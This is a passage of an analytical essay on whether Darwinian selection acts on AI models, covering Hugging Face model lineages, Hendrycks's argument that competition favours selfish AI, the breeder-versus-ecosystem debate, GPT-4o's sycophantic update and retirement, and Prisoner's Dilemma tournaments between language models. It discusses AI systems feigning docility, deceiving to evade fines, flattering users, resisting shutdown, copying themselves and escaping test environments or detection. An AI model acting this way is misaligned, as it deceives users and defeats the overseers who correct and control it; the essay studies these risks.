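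Prices at the time barely covered the cost of running the models. The paper compares this to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of nearly identical products undercut one another until the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit. Customers benefit, but such prices leave nothing to pay for training. Laboratories can continue only while investors or a profitable parent company cover the loss, and those that run out of money will have to leave the market. Fierce competition may therefore be a stage on the way to concentration.

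Fixed costs limit the number of firms a market can support. Suppose customers pay $60 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and staying at the frontier costs each laboratory $15 billion a year. The market can then support four equal firms. If the cost of staying at the frontier doubles and the $60 billion stays the same, it can support two. This doesn't imply that the same firm will always be the best of them.

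### Who has led in AI

The leading language model has changed often. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held the top place for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Epoch counted 17 changes of leader between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the summer of 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

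This is strong evidence against the idea that whoever leads in AI at a given moment will keep the lead, but much weaker evidence that the field is open. Epoch ranks models, not firms, so presumably some of the 17 changes were a laboratory overtaking its own earlier model. Even if every change had been between firms, three laboratories could trade the lead every seven weeks for ten years without a fourth ever reaching the top.

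The leading group seems small and fairly stable. In the September 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, Anthropic and OpenAI led and Meta was third. All three were already among the ten highest-ranked developers in Korinek and Vipra's list of November 2024, though in a different order and on a different measure. Outside the group, models that anyone can download have been only about four months behind in 2026 on Epoch AI's index, but a developer can have a nearly equal model without having the leaders' customers or computing power.

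Concentration is greater among the suppliers. Korinek and Vipra cite a February 2024 estimate that Nvidia controlled 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, and it supplied all the leading laboratories. At the time, GPT-4 was about to lose first place on Epoch's index. The lead has since changed 17 times among the laboratories' models, while Nvidia has remained, by any measure, the largest seller of the chips that most of them run on.

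## Whether selection acts on AI systems

When one laboratory's model overtakes another's, people readily call it survival of the fittest. Whether it meets Lewontin's three conditions for selection depends on what counts as a member of the population. Trained models, families of models, prompts, chatbot personas and companies are all candidates, and some meet the conditions better than others.

### Trained weights

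Training sets a model's weights, the numbers (often many billions) that determine its responses. It usually adjusts one set of weights a little at a time to reduce errors. There is no population to select from, so the process is closer to an individual learning than to natural selection.

Once training is over, anyone who has the file can copy the weights exactly. Heredity is then perfect, but there is no variation. If a company runs a million copies of one model, selection can't change the make-up of that population, because all its members are identical. Evolution needs copying that is accurate but not perfect. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich treat most computer viruses as only marginally Darwinian because they multiply at different rates but have no source of mutations. They also ask whether the variation in AI will come from copying errors or from deliberate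 changes. At present, nearly all of it seems to be deliberate.

### The Hugging Face family trees

The best record of these deliberate changes comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and adapt. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on the site and traces which ones developers built from which others.

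Developers commonly derive a new model from an existing one in four ways. They can fine-tune it by training it further, quantise it by storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware, attach a small set of extra weights called an adapter, or merge it with another model. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 descendants when the data were collected. Of these, 18 were direct offspring, five fine-tuned and 13 quantised, and only two of the 18 had offspring themselves.

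Laufer and colleagues treated each model's metadata as its DNA. Metadata are short labels for things such as the model's licence, task and supported languages. Related fine-tuned models had considerably more similar labels than random pairs did, so there is some heredity. The labels also changed quickly. Across about 320,000 pairs of parent and child, the child had a different licence 15 per cent of the time and a different task 23 per cent of the time.

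The 20 most common licences can be ranked so that 84 per cent of these changes go in the same direction, broadly from restrictive commercial licences to permissive ones. Some of the changes may have broken the terms of the parent's licence. Models also tended to go from supporting many languages to English alone, and a child's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's.

Siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which random mutation would not produce. Suppose each child has a chance *m* of changing a label, independently of its siblings, and every change is to the same new value. A child's label then matches its parent's with probability 1 − *m*, and two siblings' labels match with probability (1 − *m*)² + *m*². Siblings are more like each other than like their parent only if *m* is above one half. If *m* were 15 per cent, a child would match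 its parent 85 per cent of the time and its sibling 74.5 per cent of the time. The resemblance between siblings therefore probably comes from labels that most children in a family change in the same way. Part of it may arise only because a fine-tuned model's labels include its parent's name, which siblings share and the parent lacks.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that the trends are responses to pressure from the market and from developers' habits. That may be right, but the trends are not yet evidence of selection, because a change between parent and child belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation, not the selection term. Evidence of selection would have to show that models with permissive licences have more offspring than others, which the study did not test. The number of offspring does vary, as the Granite family shows, but it may depend on the developer's fame or on other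 things that a child model doesn't inherit.

Labels are also a poor substitute for weights, since a model with a new licence may behave exactly as its parent did. The trees contain only relationships that developers recorded and leave out closed models, which include most of the commercial leaders. The study is good evidence that AI models have lineages and that their descriptions change from one generation to the next, but it is still unknown whether the models in those lineages are becoming better at spreading.

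### Prompts, personas and companies

An AI agent is a model together with instructions, tools and often a memory. Much of this is text, which is easy to copy and alter. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) describes a system called Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory while it works. This changes a single agent, whereas selection requires several versions, some of which get copied more than others because of differences that the copies keep. Developers already apply selection on purpose when they generate many versions of a prompt, test them and build on the best.

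Ordinary users can spread prompts too. Adele Lopez's 2025 essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* described chatbot personas, or characters that a chatbot adopts in conversation, that seemed to pass from one user to another. Some users posted passages online that could bring out a similar character in other people's chatbots. If this works, the personas could meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, because the passages vary, people copy them, and some get copied more often. No company decides which ones spread, so of the five candidates this is probably the closest to selection without a breeder. A persona might spread even if it harms its users. Hendrycks makes this point about ideologies, using the example of Nazism, which was supposed to benefit Germans but drove millions of them to their deaths.

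The evidence for inheritance among personas is weak, though. Public posts over-represent the personas that encourage people to post, and nobody knows how many similar conversations stayed private. Two users who have never exchanged a prompt may also meet the same character because they use the same model, so similar personas need not be inherited. A better test would be to alter a passage slightly, give both versions to new users, and see whether the change survives in what they pass on and affects how often they pass it on.

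AI companies compete strongly, but Yudkowsky's doubts about corporate evolution also apply to them. New laboratories rarely descend from a single parent, and Boudry and Friederich note that natural selection "loses traction" when innovations spread freely between lineages.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks's 2023 paper is mainly about future AI agents that act with little supervision. His argument has roughly seven steps:

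1. There will be many AI agents, and they will differ, because companies, armed forces and individuals will adapt them to different uses.
2. Later agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy and imitate what works and reuse data and designs even when they train a model from scratch.
3. Some agents will spread more than others.
4. Natural selection will therefore act on AI agents.
5. Competition will make this selection strong, because organisations that insist on close human oversight will lose to those that don't.
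6. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and the things that produce altruism in nature, such as kinship and mutual dependence, are unlikely to protect humans from AIs.
7. The most influential AIs will therefore tend to be selfish, and if they are also more capable than people, people could lose control of their future.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear, even though lions don't intend to spread their genes. Similarly, Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its AI never to break the law and another that tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has all the first one's options plus illegal ones, so it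 will tend to do better if profit alone decides which AI spreads.

Steps 1 to 3 are easy to accept, and the Hugging Face data support at least the first two. Step 2 requires only the loose resemblance that Hendrycks calls retention. He expects selection to work fast, with millions or billions of AI generations in a human lifetime. The deepest lineages that Laufer and colleagues found had nearly 40 generations, which is too few for blind selection to build anything complex but more than enough for one variant to displace another. If a variant leaves ten times as many copies as its rival in each generation, it grows from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about four generations.

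Hendrycks supports step 5 with the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Developers have since moved to systems that learn for themselves and that nobody fully understands, because these perform better. This shows that competition can make developers give up transparency. It doesn't show that competition makes AI systems selfish, and for that Hendrycks relies on step 6.

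### When people choose which systems to copy

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that much follows. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. A farmer who breeds only from his calmest bulls satisfies all three, because bulls vary in temperament, calves inherit some of it, and calm bulls have more calves. If "natural selection" means anything that meets the conditions, it includes breeding, and breeding can favour docility. People have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, and they often kill dogs that attack people, or at least don't breed from them.

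Hendrycks's argument therefore seems to use "selection" in two senses. Steps 1 to 4 establish selection in the broad sense, which includes breeding. Step 6 is plausible only for blind selection, in which nobody controls what reproduces. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks sets this distinction aside in an appendix because it has little theoretical importance in biology. They agree that the distinction does not affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but it greatly affects which traits one should expect.

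By one definition, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems are domesticated by this standard, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild. Domesticated populations can still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to be vicious, and an army that kept only its most lethal AI systems would likewise be breeding for lethality.

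This is a good objection to step 6, but step 5 needs a separate answer. If a company that insists on safe systems loses its customers to less careful rivals, people will have made every choice and still reached a result none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition doesn't always work against safety. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers avoided dangerous airlines and governments regulated the industry. They admit that AI may be harder to regulate, since it has far more uses than an aircraft and engineers understand its workings less well. The outcome depends on what customers and regulators reward.

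They also consider whether a capable AI could work out which traits its developers select for and pretend to be docile. They answer that an AI with a selfish reason to pretend must already be selfish, so the pretence can't explain where the selfishness came from. This criticism of the evolutionary argument is right, but it is less reassuring about safety, because selfish goals might have some other origin. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that they have not ruled this out.

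They do agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money, blind selection could well produce a drive for self-preservation and dominance.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*). *Evolvable AI* distinguishes two ways AI could evolve. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, which Boudry and Friederich call domestication. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment that humans don't control. Tierra worked this way, though inside a sealed simulation.

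Their position lies between those of Hendrycks and his critics. They think current research is moving towards blind selection of AI systems, but they don't claim it has already begun. They also think the danger could arrive well before AI matches human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

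Evolving AI could also improve faster than organisms do, because its descendants can inherit what it has learned. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes another route from the *PNAS* paper, in which a language model might predict what it needs in order to replicate, then find and incorporate code that provides it, much as bacteria acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from other lineages.

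Boudry answered in an essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and then in a shorter letter that *PNAS* published in July. He and the three authors agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and how much breeding protects against it.

### Ability and control

Müller and colleagues object that the comparison with farm animals is misleading. Farmers select for traits like milk and meat production, which don't affect the farmers' ability to control the herd. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and humans control animals largely because humans have more of it. Selecting for it would therefore make AI systems harder to control, even if no one intended this.

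Whether this happens depends on how ability and control are related among the systems that developers choose from. Suppose a laboratory rates its models for both and builds its next generation only from the more capable half. If the two ratings are unrelated, the average rating for control stays the same. If the more capable half averages 60 out of 100 for control, the other half averages 80, and the new models inherit the trait, the average falls from 70 to 60 in one generation.

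The laboratory can also select for control directly. If half of its candidates pass a test of ability, half pass a test of control, and the results are unrelated, a quarter pass both. The more the two traits conflict, the fewer candidates will pass both, and the more tempted the laboratory will be to relax one of the tests.

Boudry replies that programmers have spent decades selecting chess computers for ability, and that these have become no harder to control, although they now play far better than any human. This is a good counterexample to the idea that greater ability always weakens control. But a chess program has no information about its owners or the computer it runs on. An agent that can write software and persuade people has many more ways to evade control, if it has any reason to use them.

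Müller and colleagues mostly describe an AI system's means of escape, while Boudry asks about its motive. He thinks a drive for self-preservation has to come from programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. Other researchers expect it to arise from almost any goal, since a system can't finish its task once someone has switched it off. That argument doesn't depend on natural selection, so refuting the evolutionary case wouldn't refute it.

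In *Reply to Boudry* (2 July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added that even careful breeding can go wrong because developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour. Rare failures are hard to find this way. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one conversation out of 100,000. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. If people have ten million conversations with the model every day, there will be about 100 disasters a day.

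Boudry accepts this risk in *What Does AI Want?* but notes that dog breeders also judged dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years, without any knowledge of genetics. The comparison supports him less than he suggests, because a dog with a hidden flaw can bite only the people near it, whereas a flaw in a widely used model is present in every copy.

### Whether many choosers amount to blind selection

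Anyone can copy and modify a model once its weights are public. Müller and colleagues argue that this looks more like ecology than husbandry, because users, hobbyists and competitors all select for different things. A laboratory may choose a docile model, but a website may later favour a version that keeps people talking or evades filters.

Boudry replies that having many breeders isn't the same as having none. Thousands of farmers produced the crop varieties of the Middle Ages without any central plan. If people modify an AI to make it addictive, the harm comes from their wish for profit, as it does when tobacco companies design cigarettes. He adds that breeders with different tastes should make it less likely that all AI systems converge on one type.

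He is right that this isn't blind selection, as long as people decide what gets copied. But his point about convergence is doubtful. The developers on Hugging Face also had different aims and no central plan, yet most of their licence changes went in the same direction. A change of licence is very different from a selfish drive, but the pattern shows that many independent choosers can push a population one way when they face similar incentives.

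Darwin had an intermediate category, unconscious selection, for people who keep their best animals without meaning to change the breed. Much of what happens to open models probably belongs there, since people make deliberate individual choices without planning the overall result. The summary from Szathmáry's institute recommends "absolute and complete" central human control over AI reproduction. This would be very hard to apply to models that are already public, because nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded.

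### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, is Müller and colleagues' main example of research that is "edging closer" to an ecosystem. It starts with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. According to Slashdot's *AI Improves At Improving Itself Using an Evolutionary Trick*, the system picks one agent from its population in each round and prompts the language model to make one change intended to improve the agent's coding. It then tests the new agent on programming problems and can use it as a parent in later rounds.

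Zhang and colleagues evolved the program around a language model while leaving the model itself unchanged. They reported that scores rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly meets Lewontin's conditions. Its agents differ, each new one inherits most of its parent's code, and those with better scores are more likely to become parents. *Real-World Robot Evolution* separates selection from reproduction in robots, and the same distinction helps to decide whether this system is a form of breeding. Software handles the reproduction, but people chose the tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. Boudry therefore calls it domesticated evolution. He seems to be right, since a farmer who uses a machine to sort his seeds by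 size is still breeding for size.

Müller and colleagues also have a point, because the system is selected for the same skill it uses to improve itself. Better coding agents may write better successors, whereas a cow that gives more milk is no better at breeding cows. If someone let such agents earn money, rent their own computers and continue for as long as they could pay their bills, the same cycle of change and testing would run without human criteria. The agents would then form an ecosystem, even if their code were at first the same as before.

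### Escape and measurable thresholds

Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect attempts to control such a population would select for escape, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million AI programs are copying themselves across the internet, and 100 of them can evade detection. Each clean-up removes 99 per cent of the ordinary programs and none of the evaders. If nothing reproduces in the meantime, this happens:

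| | Ordinary programs | Evaders | Evaders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
| After one clean-up | 9,999 | 100 | 1% |
| After two | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| After three | 1 | 100 | 99% |

The clean-ups have removed nearly all the programs, but almost any program that now multiplies will be one that can evade them. This happens only if some programs differ in a way that helps them evade the clean-ups and that their copies inherit. If all million were identical, a method that worked on one should work on the rest.

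Boudry accepts the warning and thinks that self-copying AIs will probably escape at some point. He expects an arms race without a permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which well-behaved AIs would help to hunt down the others. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. In a footnote, he acknowledges as an exception that humans exterminated several species of large animal, but he answers that escaped AIs would face much more capable opponents.

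Müller and colleagues reply that current AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, sometimes without explicit instructions. They acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution, but say it could allow an ecosystem scenario to begin. A reader of Boudry's later essay pointed to a real incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. This was a serious loss of control, but it would lead to evolution only if escaped agents left copies that differed from one another and those differences affected which copies lasted.

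The two sides also disagree about what to do while the timing is uncertain. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and call for immediate regulation because the worst outcome could be the collapse of society. Boudry objects that this principle has often done harm, for example by delaying nuclear power while coal smoke killed people. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so they disagree less in practice than it seems.

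Rana and Singh's letter, which *PNAS* published on 10 July, addresses the problem of telling when a system has moved from one scenario towards the other. They propose that regulators assess five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances without help
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions
- whether it has ways to produce variation, such as rewriting or merging
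- whether rewards, benchmarks, market success or evasion exert selection pressure
- whether it has access to browsers, cloud computers, robots or other parts of the outside world

They also want developers to keep lineage records, which would fill some of the gaps in the Hugging Face data, and to meet fixed conditions before release. For example, an agent must not acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision.

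The five properties show whether a system can evolve, but not who controls its evolution. People set the selection criteria for the Darwin Gödel Machine, even though it has at least three of the properties: its agents' code persists, changes and faces selection by benchmarks. The release conditions come closer to capturing the distinction between breeding and ecology, because an agent that can't obtain its own computers or deploy itself still depends on people to reproduce, however well it scores on everything else.

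## What "fittest" means for an AI system

If people do most of the selecting, an AI system's fitness depends mainly on what they select for. A biologist can measure a finch's success by counting its young, but a language model's success can be counted in at least three ways: the copies running on servers, the models that other developers derive from it, and the later models that keep some of its traits. Different people influence each count, and they don't all want the same thing.

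### Five filters

Training is the first filter, and it selects ways of answering rather than whole models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company gives a model a prompt, rates the responses with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

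The developer then decides whether to release the result. OpenAI tests a candidate model on skills such as maths and coding, tests its safety, and has experts try it. Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and looking at their ratings and how much they use it.

Buyers choose among released models by price, speed, quality and conversational style. If the weights are public, other developers choose which model to build on, and they may care more about its size and licence than about its test scores. When the developer releases a successor, the old model stays in service only if enough people still want it to justify the cost of running it.

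Suppose a laboratory has trained three models. Large is the most capable, Small is the cheapest, and Warm has the most agreeable manner.

| | Large | Small | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done correctly | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Price per 1,000 tasks | $30 | $3 | $10 |
| Share of trial users who like it best | 25% | 15% | 60% |
| Runs on an ordinary laptop | No | Yes | No |

Large has the best score in training. But the laboratory makes Warm the default in its chatbot, because most trial users prefer it.

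Business customers consider the cost of correcting mistakes as well as the price. If each mistake costs 5 cents, 1,000 tasks cost $13 with Small ($3 for the model plus 200 mistakes at 5 cents each), $17.50 with Warm and $35 with Large. If each mistake costs $1, the totals are $203, $160 and $130, and the order reverses. Small is the cheapest choice when a mistake costs less than 14 cents, Warm between 14 and 40 cents, and Large above 40 cents. So each model is the fittest for some customers, and all three could stay on sale.

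Other developers build on Small because they can run it themselves. When a successor arrives, Warm's users complain the loudest, so Warm stays available longer than the other two. Large came first in training but then won only among customers for whom mistakes are expensive.

Real developers make similar trade-offs. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in January 2026 the company shortened the time its GPT-5.2 model spent "thinking" in the standard setting, because users preferred faster responses. In May 2026 it announced that it would retire two older models, o3 and GPT-4.5, which few people still used. Among models that anyone can download, small and old ones often do best. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was still among the most downloaded models on Hugging Face in 2025. Any current chatbot can do far more, but BERT is free, runs on cheap hardware and is already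 part of a great deal of software. (Download counts are a rough measure, since automated systems often fetch the same model repeatedly.)

### GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o passed and failed several of these filters in turn. The company added it to ChatGPT in May 2024 and revised it several times. One revision, which reached all users on 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

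OpenAI traced this to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

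OpenAI also missed the problem when it decided to release the update. The update did well in the standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April the fault was obvious. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

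On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested. Chief executive Sam Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued things about GPT-4o, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways" (Digitpatrox, *ChatGPT-4o is coming back after massive GPT-5 backlash*, 2025). He also promised to let subscribers keep using GPT-4o while the company watched how many did (Willison, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, 2025). Within days GPT-4o was back in the standard menu for all paying users (VentureBeat, *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*).

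The protesters had different reasons for wanting to keep GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign. About 27 per cent expressed an emotional attachment, such as companionship, and about 13 per cent described a practical dependence, such as work routines built around the model. These figures cover only campaigners, who were probably more attached to GPT-4o than its typical user.

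In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That share is small partly because only paying users could choose it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.1 per cent of them would still be half a million people. Some business customers kept the model inside their own customised chatbots until 3 April, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains.

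People did the selecting at every stage, but different people used different criteria. In April 2025, users' clicks favoured flattering answers, and OpenAI gave those clicks enough weight to change the model. OpenAI then chose to release the update, and later chose to withdraw it. In August, a minority of paying customers kept an older model in service even though a rival was better by most measures. OpenAI withdrew the older model six months later, when most people had moved on.

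Some of GPT-4o's traits survived in later models. OpenAI wrote that the protesters' feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have a warmer personality and let users adjust the tone. Although very few copies of GPT-4o remained by 2026, it did fairly well if fitness is measured by inherited traits.

### Whether competition rewards selfishness and deception

Hendrycks's 2023 paper includes a fictional scenario in which AI agents become part of users' personal lives and take on human traits that appeal to compassion, making people reluctant to switch them off. GPT-4o partly fits this description because its users' attachment delayed its retirement. But there is no evidence that the model was trying to cause that delay, and the version people defended in August was not the flattering April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

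Hendrycks is more concerned about agents that break the law whenever the profit exceeds the expected fine. Suppose a violation earns a company $1 million and the fine is $10 million. If the authorities catch 5 per cent of violations, the expected fine is $500,000, so breaking the law pays. If they catch 20 per cent, the expected fine is $2 million, and obeying the law is cheaper. An agent that is good at deception might reduce the chance of being caught to 1 per cent. The fine would then have to exceed $100 million to deter it.

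*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes several other ways in which selection could produce bad traits. One is rewarding agents for doing better than others rather than for doing well. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to make its only rival lose 3. It should refuse if its survival depends on its own score, but accept if its survival depends on the difference between the two scores, which moves 2 points in its favour. Selection by rank can therefore reward spite, even when everyone ends up with less.

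Models may also pick up bad habits from human writing, such as assuming that one side's gain in a negotiation must be the other's loss. Competition can produce skills that nobody asked for. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents playing hide-and-seek learned to coordinate and use objects as tools. They present most of these effects as possibilities. They think training is the strongest selection pressure on today's leading systems, and that developers' and users' choices about which systems to replace could matter more in future.

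The usual reply is that buyers and regulators punish such traits. Companies won't keep an assistant that lies to them about their accounts, and courts can make developers pay for the harm they cause. Developers also have reputations to protect. Besides withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI pulled a revision of its o4-mini model in June 2025, less than a week after release, because automated monitoring had found an increase in flagged content.

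This reply is strongest when the buyer notices the fault and suffers from it. Flattery is a harder case because the user may enjoy it, as the users in OpenAI's trial apparently did. Buyers are an even weaker safeguard when the fault harms somebody else. If an assistant gets its owner a better deal by deceiving a stranger, the owner has a reason to keep it and recommend it to friends. The restraint then has to come from regulators, or from developers who refuse to sell such an assistant. The less often regulators detect the deception, the larger the fines have to be to deter it.

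### Tournaments between language models

Researchers have tested which kinds of behaviour succeed by letting language models play the Prisoner's Dilemma against one another. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1 point. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets none. Defecting earns more points in a single round, but in a longer match the other player can retaliate.

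The better choice therefore depends on how long the match is likely to last. Tit for Tat is a simple strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. If a match has a probability *p* of ending after each round, a player who always cooperates with Tit for Tat can expect 3/*p* points, and one who always defects can expect 5 + (1 − *p*)/*p*. At *p* = 0.10, the cooperator can expect 30 points and the defector 14. At *p* = 0.75, the cooperator can expect 4 points and the defector about 5.3. Their expected scores are equal at *p* = 0.5.

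Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put small models from Google and OpenAI into tournaments with ten standard strategies, including Tit for Tat. Each tournament began with 24 agents, two of each kind, and every agent played every other in each of five phases. After a phase, strategies with higher scores per move got more places in the next. The researchers told the models how likely the match was to end. These are the results for the more advanced pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini:

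| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini cooperated | GPT cooperated | Gemini agents in phase 5 | GPT agents in phase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

GPT did slightly better in long matches, and Gemini eliminated it in short ones. The results also depended on the opponents. When the researchers kept a randomly playing agent in the 10 per cent tournament, Gemini finished with three agents and GPT with two. In another tournament, with only three language models, a statistical algorithm and a random player, every language model cooperated more than 92 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was the most likely to cooperate again after being exploited, yet it finished with five agents, compared with six for Gemini and three for GPT.

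In the 75 per cent tournament, selection raised Gemini's share of the population because Gemini did best against its neighbours, but it left nearly everyone worse off. In the last phase, the only other survivors were eight copies of a suspicious version of Tit for Tat that starts by defecting. When Gemini defected too, each player scored 1 point a round, a third of what each would have scored if both had cooperated.

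The small differences in these results deserve little weight, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once and rounded the numbers of agents after every phase. Their formula multiplies a strategy's numbers by the square of its score relative to the average. Two agents that score 10 per cent above average should become 2 × 1.1² = 2.42 agents, which rounds back to two. They need an advantage of about 12 per cent to gain a third. Payne and Alloui-Cros call the 25 per cent condition an "equilibrium sweet spot" because the population hardly changed. Rounding may explain much of that stability, but it can't explain Gemini's victory in the short matches.

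Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, used newer models and many more runs. He asked each model to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, which it then turned into computer code. Populations of 12 agents played matches of 1,000 rounds, and higher scorers were more likely to reproduce, until one of the three attitudes had taken over. He repeated this 500 times for each condition. In some conditions every move had a 10 per cent chance of being the opposite of what the player intended. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over, using each model's standard prompt:

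| Author of the strategies | Equal start | Equal start, with errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| If luck alone decided | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Aggressive agents did worse than chance in every case, even when they made up eight of the 12 agents at the start. This is evidence against the idea that selection always favours the ruthless. But most of this disadvantage disappeared when agents made errors, probably because an accidental defection can start retaliation between agents that would otherwise have cooperated.

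Another reason aggression did badly is that the models weren't very good at it. With the standard prompt, Claude's aggressive strategies earned about 61 per cent as much as its cooperative ones. When Zúñiga Bolívar had Claude criticise and rewrite its strategies, the figure rose to 91 per cent, and aggressive majorities took over in 59 per cent of runs without errors, up from 12 per cent. Cooperation may therefore lose some of its advantage as models become better strategists.

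In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 people who each used an AI assistant with a selfish or a public-spirited attitude. People compared results and tended to copy the model and attitude of someone whose assistant had earned more. In larger groups, this imitation led to mostly selfish populations in which everyone did poorly.

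One of the games shows why group size matters. Each player can keep 1 point or put it into a common fund, which is doubled and shared equally. If everyone contributes, everyone gets 2 points, and if nobody does, everyone gets 1. In a group of four, a player who contributes gets half a point of it back. In a group of 64, the player gets back only about 0.03 points. The others can also barely tell whether any one player has contributed, so it is hard to reward those who do. Selfish assistants spread in this simulation because the loss they cause falls mostly on others.

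Current models did not acquire their habits by surviving such games. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared five models with a simulation of evolving strategies. As the stakes rose, the models cooperated more overall, while defection became more common in the simulation. A model's behaviour today is therefore a poor guide to what would spread if models were selected more strongly by their results.

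### From "fitter" to "better"

Winning one of these contests doesn't mean the winner deserved to win. Herbert Spencer made this distinction in 1872, when he replied to James Martineau that the survivors are those best suited to their conditions, and that what people would call inferiority is often the reason they survive. But he was also confident that the process led to improvement in the long run. In *Social Statics* (1851), written before he coined "survival of the fittest", he had no objection to private charity but argued against state relief for the poor, partly because he thought hardship removed the unfit and would gradually produce people better suited to social life.

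The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, attacked this step in his 1893 Oxford lecture, *Evolution and Ethics*. He thought "fittest" misled people because it sounded like "best", which has a moral flavour. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, he said, the fittest organisms there might be lichens and the microscopic algae that turn snow red, which nobody would call progress. He concluded that a society improves by resisting the struggle for existence, and should aim to make as many people as possible fit to survive.

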